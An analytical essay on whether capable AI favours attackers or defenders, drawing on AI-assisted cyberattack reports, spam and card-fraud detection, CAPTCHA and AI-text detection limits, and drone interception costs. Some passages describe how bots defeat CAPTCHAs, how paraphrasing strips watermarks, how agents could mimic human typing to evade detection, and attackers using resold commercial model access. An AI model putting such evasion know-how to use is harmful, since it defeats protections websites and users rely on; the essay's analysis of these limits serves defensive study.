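On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

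The rise doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier reports. Patches repair flaws in software, but many attackers got in through weaknesses no patch would fix, such as a forgotten key. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes Michael Jepson, who tests companies' defenses, as saying that weak passwords and badly configured systems are common causes of break-ins. A software maker could therefore repair many flaws while its customers became less safe.

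The pattern fits the structure view well, because AI made it easy to check a huge number of possible entry points, and some were unsecured. It also supports a modest version of the preparation view, since organizations that had taken basic security measures were mostly safe. But the opportunity to prepare did not protect organizations that hadn't used it.

Events so far don't directly support the view that attackers will win through new methods. That isn't strong evidence against the view, because attackers don't need new methods while the old ones work. In the guard's game, an attacker ignores a hidden target if he can get more from one he already knows about. Even leading models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta mostly used basic methods when they got into outside systems during security tests in the summer. We would learn more about new methods by watching attackers who face well-defended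 targets.

Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal information between October 1 and 16, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from ten a day in September, when they reported 303 cases. They reported 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number may be higher.

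Xinhua does not attribute the surge to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), from the website Nippon.com, says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but "many" could mean a fifth or most of them. One attack can also lead to several reports. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a sharp rise in breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send out email for others. If an attacker breaches one supplier that serves 50 businesses, all 50 may have to file a report.

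The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on December 5, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" where others would write "artificial intelligence", so the warning's title does not mean that attackers have superintelligent AI in the sense used here. The warning confirms that the problem reaches well beyond Britain and Japan, but gives no incident count to compare with earlier months.

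### What the counts leave out

A rise in successful attacks can hide an improvement in defense. Suppose attackers used to make 1,000 attempts a month and 1% succeeded, resulting in 10 break-ins. With AI, they make 10,000 attempts a month, but better defenses cut the success rate to 0.5%. Break-ins rise to 50 a month even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

Attackers could still gain an advantage even if a smaller share of their attempts succeeded. If an attempt used to cost $100 and succeed one time in 100, and now costs $10 and succeeds one time in 200, the average cost of a successful break-in has fallen from $10,000 to $2,000. Unless defense has also become five times cheaper, the offense-defense balance has moved toward the attackers. Measuring that shift would require knowing how many attempts failed and how much both sides spent, and the autumn reports contain neither.

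The larger problem is that the groups in these reports had very different AI. Mozilla and some other software makers used one of the best models in the world before the public could. The attackers seen by the NCSC mostly made do with cheaper models or illegal access. The victims in Japan included a discount retailer, a restaurant chain and a university, and few of them are likely to have had AI defenders as good as the attackers' AI. The NCSC says that autonomous defense cannot yet be relied on.

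The attackers' models were probably not far behind the best. Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (2026) cites a July finding by British and American government institutes that leading open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten a year earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so that lag would have given everyone a comparable model between August and November, when attacks rose. The timing could be a coincidence. Attackers who exploit forgotten keys don't need a model that good, and a low price may have mattered more to them than greater skill. Defenders can use open models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in.

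In 2026, therefore, there were two contests in which one side had better AI. Software makers with excellent AI repaired flaws in record numbers, and for months attackers did not visibly exploit more of them. Attackers with good AI then went after organizations that had little or none, and break-ins rose. All four views fit both results, because none denies that the side with better AI has an advantage.

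A fairer test would compare similar organizations attacked with the same tools, some with an AI defender as capable as the attacker's model and some without one. If equal AI restores the old balance, organizations with a matching defender should suffer about as many break-ins per attempt as they did before either side had AI. If the outcome depends on structure instead, break-ins among them should still vary widely with how many systems each one runs and how well it has configured them. Insurers and security companies probably already hold much of the data, since they know which customers have had break-ins and what protection each was using.

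## Spam and payment fraud: two long contests between learning systems

Spam and card fraud provide the longest record we have of attackers and machine-learning defenses adapting to each other. AI attacks on computer networks are too recent to show what happens once both sides have had years to adapt. Email providers have used machine learning against spam for more than twenty years, and banks have long used it against card fraud. Spammers and thieves once adapted mostly by hand, but they now have capable AI too.

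### Filter, evasion, retraining

A simple spam filter learns from old email how strongly each word suggests spam. Suppose "free" adds 3 points to a message's score, "pills" adds 4, and the filter blocks anything above zero. On a mailing list for linguists, a word like "syntax" might subtract 2. A spammer whose message scores 7 can get it through by adding four such words, which lower the score to −1. Each time the filter's owner retrains it on the new spam, the spammer looks for other words.

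*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first systematic analysis of this cycle as a game. In its model, the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains a fixed amount if the message gets through. The spammer finds the changes that would fool the filter with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is smaller than the gain. A filter built on this model can check whether a spammer would have produced an innocent-looking message by disguising a more obvious one.

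The researchers tested the idea on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could make up to 20 changes to each message.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by an ordinary filter | Spam missed by a filter that expects the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, a defender who expected it restored the original result almost exactly, as the old-balance view predicts. When the spammer used synonyms, the defender recovered most, but not all, of what it had lost. The defender also had the advantage of moving last and knowing the penalty the spammer faced for each change, while the spammer knew the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, but showed that an attacker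 can learn enough about some simple filters to get past them.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest over repeated rounds, the filter's results alternated between two levels indefinitely. Once the spammer had used certain innocent words, the retrained filter treated them as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The next filter then saw them only in genuine email and treated them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer went back to using them.

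This happened partly because the spammer reacted only to the previous filter. Two people who play rock-paper-scissors by always choosing whatever would have won the last round will also keep repeating the same sequence of moves. Dritsoula et al. (2017) calculated all the equilibria of a related game. At an equilibrium, neither side has a reason to change its strategy, so better players need not cycle forever.

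### How spam survived good filters

Real filters have also become less effective at times. iTnews' *Spam filters less effective, report says* describes a test by Virus Bulletin, an independent testing organization, in which many filters missed twice as much spam as they had a few months earlier. The tester suspected that spammers were sending more spam from legitimate systems they had broken into. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported in November that catch rates had improved after declining earlier that year.

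Over a longer period, spam has become a much smaller share of email. The security company Kaspersky put it at 85.2% in 2009 (*Spam evolution*) and 44.99% in 2025 (Kaspersky, 2026).

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam messages per genuine message |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 4.6 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 4.1 |
| 2015 | just over 55% | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 47.3% | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 0.8 |

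People see very little of this spam. In *VBSpam email security comparative review*, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 97,781 spam messages through 11 filters in May 2026. Nine caught more than 99.3% of the spam and blocked none of 1,177 ordinary genuine messages. The best missed about a dozen spam messages. A free, open-source filter caught only 68% and blocked 39 genuine messages, so the quality of the defender's tools still matters a lot.

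The best filters were about as good ten years earlier. One product in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) caught 99.95% of spam. But at such high catch rates, a fall from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the spam in people's inboxes. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam and other threats, and blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. That is about 14 billion a day, so if one in 1,000 got through, people would receive around 14 million spam emails a day.

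Spammers carried on because each message cost them almost nothing. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to point to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy. In 26 days, nearly 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12.5 million, worth a total of $2,731.88.

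Hiring someone else to send those messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of Storm's spam and estimated that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day, though they warned against assuming that other campaigns performed similarly.

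Filters had already stopped nearly all spam. Of every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts, about seven reached a Gmail inbox, two reached a Yahoo inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. If a filter improves enough to let through only a tenth as many messages, a spammer can make up for it by sending ten times as many, provided sending stays cheap. Better filters protected readers but also encouraged spammers to send more, and email companies had to pay for the computers to process the extra mail.

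High volume also helped the defenders. A campaign that needs millions of messages for each sale gives a large email company millions of examples to learn from. Storm varied every message slightly to hide the resemblance, and Google says that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019) reports Google's claim that new machine-learning tools were catching another 100 million spam messages a day, or one for every 15 of Gmail's 1.5 billion users. Filters that already catch nearly all spam can catch only a little more, even with much better AI.

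### Changing the conditions

Defenders did more damage to the spam business when they targeted what spammers needed besides a clever message. In November 2008, McColo, a network behind much of the world's spam, went offline. Google's *2008* (2009) reports that spam fell by 70%, then grew by 156% from that lower level, which would have returned it to about three quarters of its original level. In 2010, the authorities shut down the control centers of several networks of hijacked computers. Kaspersky credited this with the first prolonged fall in spam, but some owners of such networks soon started moving to countries where they expected less trouble from the law.

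Banks were harder to replace than web addresses. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that researchers found just three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handling the payments for 95% of the goods that spam advertised. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. A seller who loses his bank may need weeks to find another, and may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank held to cover refunds.

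McCoy and colleagues followed 40 groups of sellers for two years, while companies whose products the groups were copying tried to cut off the sellers' payments. Investigators bought from a seller to find out which bank took the money, then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which put pressure on the bank. After a complaint, the next purchase went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 45% when a seller stopped using an account for another reason. In another 21% of cases, the researchers couldn't buy from the seller again, but this also happened 18% of the time without a complaint.

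These averages combine industries that fared very differently. Most of the pharmacies kept going by changing banks. Software counterfeiters did much worse because investigators pursued every new account the counterfeiters opened. One participant in an online forum wrote that all the groups selling counterfeit software had closed. Pressure on banks worked best when it was persistent enough that no new bank wanted the business.

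The sellers then had to defend themselves against investigators. Some pharmacies telephoned their customers or demanded a copy of a driver's license, and one person who advertised for them complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) later described how payment companies working for counterfeiters screened out test purchases with the same kind of anti-fraud software that honest shops use. The investigators now had the attacker's advantage, because they needed only one test purchase to succeed, while the sellers had to stop every one without losing too many customers.

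Email companies also changed the rules for sending email. For decades, a spammer could put almost anyone's address in the "From" line. Sender authentication lets the receiving company check that a message comes from the organization it names. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Google began requiring some form of authentication. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says the company began enforcing its rules more strictly in November 2025, partly by rejecting messages.

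Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Some of that drop came from honest companies setting up authentication, so the figure overstates the harm to spammers. Attackers have also learned to send from real accounts. Răileanu and Luca describe two messages that passed authentication: a fake purchase order from a business account that an attacker had probably taken over, and a fake warning about a web address that arrived as a notification from Jira, a widely used workplace service.

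Authentication has made it much harder to forge an address, but it doesn't show whether the person using a genuine account is honest. It still hinders attackers, because they have to open or steal an account, and the company that runs the account can close it.

### Card fraud and false alarms

Payment companies also made fraud harder by changing how payments work. Chips made cards much harder to forge, so thieves moved to online shopping, where they needed only the card's details. The European Central Bank put fraud at 0.038% of the value of card spending in 2012, 0.036% in 2019 and 0.028% in 2021. By 2021, more than four fifths of the losses came from payments made without the physical card. The fall after 2019 coincided with European rules that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, for many online payments.

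The amount stolen still rose, from about €1.33 billion in 2012 to €1.53 billion in 2021, because people spent much more with their cards. The fraud rate also doesn't include what banks and shops spent on prevention, the sales they lost by refusing honest customers, or the time customers spent entering codes. All of these could grow while the rate stayed flat or fell.

Because fraud is rare, a detector that seldom flags honest payments can still refuse far more honest customers than fraudsters. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Among 100,000 payments, it catches 90 of the 100 frauds and flags 999 of the 99,900 honest payments, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct.

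| Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90% |

Flagging fewer honest payments greatly raises the share of fraud alarms that are correct, while catching more frauds barely changes it. But it is difficult to flag fewer honest payments when thieves imitate honest customers. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of a thief who discovers that large payments attract attention and makes many small ones instead. A bank that flags small payments too will annoy far more people.

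Filtering spam is much easier because spam is so common. If 45% of email is spam, a detector that again catches 90% of it and wrongly flags 1% of genuine email is right in about 99% of its alarms. Filters still have to let some spam through to avoid blocking genuine messages. In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary filter missed 94 undisguised spam messages when blocking a genuine message was treated as ten times as bad as missing a spam message, and 165 when it was treated as a thousand times as bad. False alarms harm the defender but not the attacker, so the defender keeps this disadvantage even if both sides have equally good AI.

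Banks can refuse fewer honest payments by checking a suspicious payment again instead of refusing it immediately. Suppose the bank in the first example sends a code to the customer whenever its detector raises an alarm. If this second check stops nine in ten of the thieves and one in 50 of the honest customers, the bank blocks 81 frauds and only about 20 honest payments, so about 80% of its refusals are correct.

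But the code doesn't help if a thief persuades the customer to hand it over or make the payment herself. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported that criminals tricked people into sending about £450 million in 2024, and took about £720 million through payments that customers hadn't authorized. Criminals steal online accounts in the same way. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes fake voting pages, often for children's contests, that asked visitors for the code that protects their WhatsApp account.

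### What generative AI has changed since 2024

Anyone can now use AI to write a convincing message in almost any language, but Kaspersky's figures don't yet show a surge in spam. Spam's share of email fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. The company blocked 15% more malicious attachments but 38% fewer attempts to follow links to fraudulent sites. These last two figures depend on how many people use Kaspersky's products, and none of the figures separates AI-written messages from the rest.

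Kaspersky's report for 2025 also describes criminals using AI as bait. For example, they set up fake payment pages for ChatGPT subscriptions and sold a betting service in which ChatGPT would supposedly do all the work. Two of the three attacks that Răileanu and Luca singled out as especially hard to filter used short, plain emails that a person could have written in a minute. These emails were hard to filter because they came from accounts that filters treated as safe and hid the harmful part behind a link in an attached document.

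Better writing may matter more in attacks that used to be too expensive. Suppose a criminal studies each target and writes a personal message, and one message in 1,000 earns $1,000. Each message is worth $1 on average. If it takes $5 of a person's time, the criminal loses money, but if AI can do the work for five cents, he makes an average of 95 cents a message. He can also send 1,000 different messages instead of millions of similar ones, which would give filters much less to learn from.

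The filter tests are poorly suited to detecting this change. Nearly 80% of the spam in the May 2026 test came from Project Honey Pot, which collects email sent to decoy addresses. A criminal who has studied his target will write to that person's real address instead. The high catch rates therefore show that filters can still handle mass spam, but are much weaker evidence that filters can stop attacks tailored to one person.

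### Why a small leak is tolerable here

Spammers and card thieves have mostly failed to overwhelm email and payments, despite having had decades to look for new methods. This is good evidence that defenders can keep up with attackers who want money. Such attackers stop when an attack costs more than it earns, so defenders don't have to make fraud impossible. A bank can also decide it is cheaper to refund some thefts than to refuse more honest payments.

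An attacker who wants to destroy something may not care whether the attack pays for itself. Most people are satisfied with a filter that stops 99.9% of spam, but a defense that stopped 99.9% of attempts to release a deadly engineered disease would still leave a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeded.

Rare attacks are also harder to pick out. Suppose one in every million orders to a company that makes DNA comes from someone building a biological weapon. In a million orders, a detector with the same error rates as the bank's would flag about 10,000 innocent ones and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous one. The company might reasonably accept that many delays to stop a biological weapon, but a bank that held up 10,000 honest payments to stop one theft would soon lose customers.

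## Bot detection: what happens when the imitation becomes perfect

Spam filters and fraud detectors work because a fake message or payment usually differs in some way from a genuine one. Better AI makes the fakes more like the genuine ones, and once the two match exactly, even a superintelligent detector can only guess. Websites have been approaching that limit for almost thirty years as they try to tell human visitors from bots, programs that visit sites automatically.

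### Tests that only people could pass

In 1997 the search engine AltaVista started requiring visitors to type distorted letters correctly before they could add a page to its index. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later named such tests CAPTCHAs, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart." The economic idea, described in *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), was that a puzzle that takes a person a few seconds but is hard to automate would stop anyone who wanted to open thousands of accounts. The inventors noted in 2003 that anyone who wrote a program to pass the test would also advance AI research.

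Programs learned to read distorted text, and websites moved on to pictures of traffic lights and sliding puzzle pieces. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their results with those of the best bots from earlier studies.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
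|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox | 3–5 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, pictures | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha, pictures | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The researchers estimated people's accuracy on distorted text from how often they agreed with one another. Ignoring differences in capital letters raises the estimate to between 73% and 93%, still below the bots' figure. Google's reCAPTCHA picture test would turn away 19% of people on their first attempt and only 15% of bots. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) later found no significant difference in the number of challenges bots and people had to solve.

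The tests also drive people away. In a follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 30% of participants quit before the end, even though they were being paid. Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old needed about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that websites should abandon this version of reCAPTCHA. According to Rijo's figures, attackers can pay a service $1 to $3 to solve a thousand of these challenges.

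CAPTCHAs still partly work. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of puzzle, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% when only the answer counted. On the eight kinds where the researchers could also check how a model clicked and dragged, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% when those movements counted too, and no model scored above 45%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes new puzzles that held up well against the leading models of early 2026 and made each attempt expensive for the attacker.

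Stronger models released since then have had mixed results. In September, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discussed one of Anthropic's most capable models, which went over a simple odd-one-out puzzle so many times that the puzzle expired. The same month, *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까* (심, 2026) reported that AI had completed a 48-stage game built around CAPTCHAs.

Bots still fail some tests because they lack skills that a superintelligent AI should have. A puzzle that most people can solve in a few seconds won't keep such an AI out. Websites could test for human weaknesses instead, such as slow typing, but a capable program can slow down and make mistakes on purpose.

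### The limit on detection

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that the best possible detector is limited by how much human and machine output differ. They measure this difference by total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between how often any feature, or combination of features, appears in the two kinds of output. TV runs from 0 to 1. If 60% of AI-written hotel reviews and 50% of human ones mention the weather, and nothing else separates them better, TV is 0.1.

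A detector can flag a larger share of AI texts than of human texts, but the gap can be at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of text. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human reviews can catch at most 11% of AI reviews.

A detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random AI text as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging the limit over every possible rate of false alarms gives

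AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

The proof applies to any two kinds of output, including voices and mouse movements, and to any detector, however intelligent. Equal improvements in AI therefore don't help both sides equally, because a better imitator lowers the limit on detection, and a better detector can only get closer to that limit. In theory, training a generative adversarial network ends with perfect fakes and a detector that can only guess, yet LeCun compared protective AI to the detector in such a network.

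An AI company can keep TV high by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. In one of Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, a detector caught 99.3% of watermarked passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. After a second AI paraphrased the passages several times, the detector caught 9.7%. An attacker who runs his own model can also leave the watermark out. The researchers also showed that a person can learn the pattern and write text that contains it, so a watermark doesn't prove that AI wrote a passage.

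### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to judge. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences between a bot's posts and a person's add up. Suppose 55% of a bot's posts have some feature, compared with 45% of a person's, a TV of 0.1 per post. A detector looks at several posts from one account and labels the account a bot if more than half have the feature. The last column shows what happens if better imitation narrows the gap to 50.5% against 49.5%, a TV of 0.01.

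| Posts examined | Accounts identified correctly, TV = 0.1 | Accounts identified correctly, TV = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% |
| 400 | 98% | 58% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 40,000 | nearly 100% | 98% |

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of posts a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing, and that it needs more if the posts depend on one another. When that distance becomes ten times smaller, the detector needs a hundred times as many posts. They think human writing is too varied for AI to match exactly. If AI ever did match it, no number of posts would be enough to tell the two apart.

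While the website waits for enough samples to be reasonably sure about the bot in the example, the bot can publish 400 posts, and the website has to keep a record of everything each account does. An attacker with 40,000 posts to publish can also spread them over 400 accounts. The detector then has only 100 posts from each and gets 16% of the accounts wrong, unless it can link them to each other.

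Some defenders have only one sample to judge. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts social media accounts with student essays, where a teacher may have only one text. A hospital receptionist also has only one sample when a caller with the director's voice asks for a password.

### Where detection still works

Today's bots are far from perfect imitations. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven AI agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted whole sentences or typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A program that looked at such behavior separated the agents from the students almost perfectly, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, caught only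 one of the seven agents.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two detectors classified 39% and 35% of AI agents as human. A third caught every agent, but it relied on accidental signs such as a lack of scrolling, which an attacker could easily fix. Companies sell most of these agents as assistants and have little reason to make them type like people, but an attacker would.

These detectors also collect a lot of information about honest visitors. The newest version of reCAPTCHA gives each visitor a score instead of showing a puzzle. According to Rijo, such scores can draw on mouse movements, typing rhythm, browser details and, in Google's case, its own cookies.

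AI imitation has succeeded more clearly in music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. When Deezer's survey played people two AI songs and one human song, 97% couldn't tell the difference. According to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's data suggest that 57% have some.

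Deezer's software can detect AI music that people can't. It identified more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, and Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams. The company says it filters out 99.9% of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), though it can't count the tracks its software misses. The software is trained mainly on music from popular generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer says it is getting better at recognizing music from generators it has no examples of, but a generator built specifically to fool it would be a harder test.

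Deezer can also catch fraudsters by how they play the music. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If a play pays a third of a cent, a fraudster needs 300,000 plays to earn $1,000, which gives Deezer a large sample of their behavior even if the song is a perfect imitation. Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fake, and in July 2026 it announced that it would delete the AI tracks involved.

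### From recognition to proof of identity

An imitator can copy anything it observes, but it can't copy a secret key it has never seen. Defenders who can no longer recognize a fake can therefore ask for something that intelligence alone can't produce, as email companies did when they began to require authentication. This works only if even superintelligent AI can't break the cryptography.

Websites also have reason to make this change because many bots are now welcome. According to Rijo, bots made 57.4% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026. Fortune (2026) notes that such counts include only bots that identify themselves or match a known pattern, so the true share may be higher. An airline may be happy to sell a ticket to someone's AI assistant, but it needs to know whom the assistant works for and what it has permission to buy. Bots can already sign their requests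 cryptographically, but only honest ones have a reason to do so.

Device makers can also vouch for visitors. Since 2022, Apple's devices have been able to give websites a token confirming that a request comes from genuine hardware, so the visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle. But an AI can operate genuine hardware, and an attacker can buy a thousand phones for it to use. People with old or unusual devices may also be unable to provide a token.

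In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way for people to prove that they are human. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and gives her one credential. She can then show a website that she holds a credential without revealing her name. She does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement and reveals nothing else. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of how to design such systems, describes using iris scans to stop anyone from getting two credentials.

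The credential is mainly useful for limiting how many accounts an attacker can open. It doesn't show who is at the keyboard, since its owner can sell it or let an AI use it. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts can get past 10,000 reCAPTCHA challenges for $10 to $30. If each account required a different person's credential and people rented theirs out for $20, he would have to pay $200,000.

Personhood credentials would also cause serious problems for honest people. An issuer that checks applicants by video could mistake an AI-generated face for a real one, so people might have to appear in person. Those without identity papers could have trouble getting a credential, and some people won't want their eyes scanned. An issuer could also shut someone out of much of the internet by refusing her a credential.

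Websites can deter bots without detecting them by making every visitor do some computation. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, makes each visitor's browser do a calculation before a page loads. If the calculation takes two seconds, someone who reads 50 pages loses less than two minutes. Copying ten million pages would take about 5,600 hours of computing, but at three cents an hour that costs only about $170. A longer calculation would stop more bots but also more people, especially those with slow phones. Cloudflare offers a system that charges only AI bots, but it has to detect them first, so a bot that passes for a person reads for free.

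With equal and very capable AI on both sides, defenders will therefore have to rely on proof of identity instead of recognition, and they can win only where they can demand that proof. If a hospital requires a doctor's key to change a patient's drug dose, even a perfect imitation of the doctor's voice won't get the dose changed. Military aircraft similarly answer a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly, but a plane that doesn't answer may be an airliner, so its silence isn't enough reason to shoot it down. Nor can a hospital demand a credential from everyone who calls for an ambulance, so an attacker could flood its emergency line with convincing calls, and the staff would have to treat each one as real.

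## What stays scarce when both sides have cheap intelligence: money, material and time

A website that can't recognize bots can still make their owners spend resources on each visit. Similarly, if intelligence becomes abundant on both sides of a conflict, the outcome may depend more on whatever stays scarce. Weapons are a good test of this because their prices are often public and stopping a missile usually takes another physical object.

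### The price of an attack and the price of stopping it

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender must spend to stop an attack, divided by what the attack costs. A ratio above 1 is bad for the defender, which is the reverse of the offense-defense ratio.

Russia attacks Ukraine mostly with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on hitting their targets. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, assumes each one costs $35,000. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) estimates the price at about $70,000 in 2025, down from roughly $200,000 in 2022. Interceptor prices are less uncertain. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* lists prices for two air-to-air missiles, the Sidewinder and the AMRAAM. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the price of the newest Patriot interceptor, and Just Security gives that of the Sting, a Ukrainian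 interceptor drone.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | Ratio against a $70,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting | $2,500 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sidewinder | $447,000 | 13 | 6 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 29 | 15 |
| Patriot | $3.9 million | 111 | 56 |

These ratios hold only if every shot hits. If a Sting hits half the time, each kill costs $5,000, which is still a seventh of the cheaper drone's price.

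A defender can sustain a bad cost ratio if it has enough money, but in the example below the choice of interceptor matters far more than which country is richer. President Zelenskyy said that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If each cost $100,000, that would buy 120,000 of them. Stopping each with one Patriot missile would cost $468 billion, nearly five times the $95 billion that the US government requested for munitions in its 2027 defense budget. With interceptors that cost $5,000 per kill, stopping them all would cost $600 million.

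The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that we should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. A $4 million interceptor that protects a $2.5 billion destroyer is worth firing if the incoming weapon has more than a 0.16% chance of sinking the ship. This justifies firing once, but the ratio still matters to a defender who has to fire every night for years.

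The price of an interceptor can also understate the loss from firing it. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used against the ballistic missile that arrives an hour later, and no cheap weapon can stop a ballistic missile. When Iran launched 200 of them at Israel in October 2024, Israel saved interceptors by letting through some that it judged less destructive.

### Ukraine's drone war in 2026

Up to the end of 2024, about 90% of Shaheds failed to reach their targets. Even so, Russia spent about $350,000 per target hit, compared with around $1 million using its most cost-effective missile. If Ukraine had stopped 95%, the cost per hit would have doubled to $700,000. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* reports that 15% to 20% of Shaheds were hitting their targets in 2025, so if the price per drone stayed the same, the cost per hit fell to between $175,000 and $233,000.

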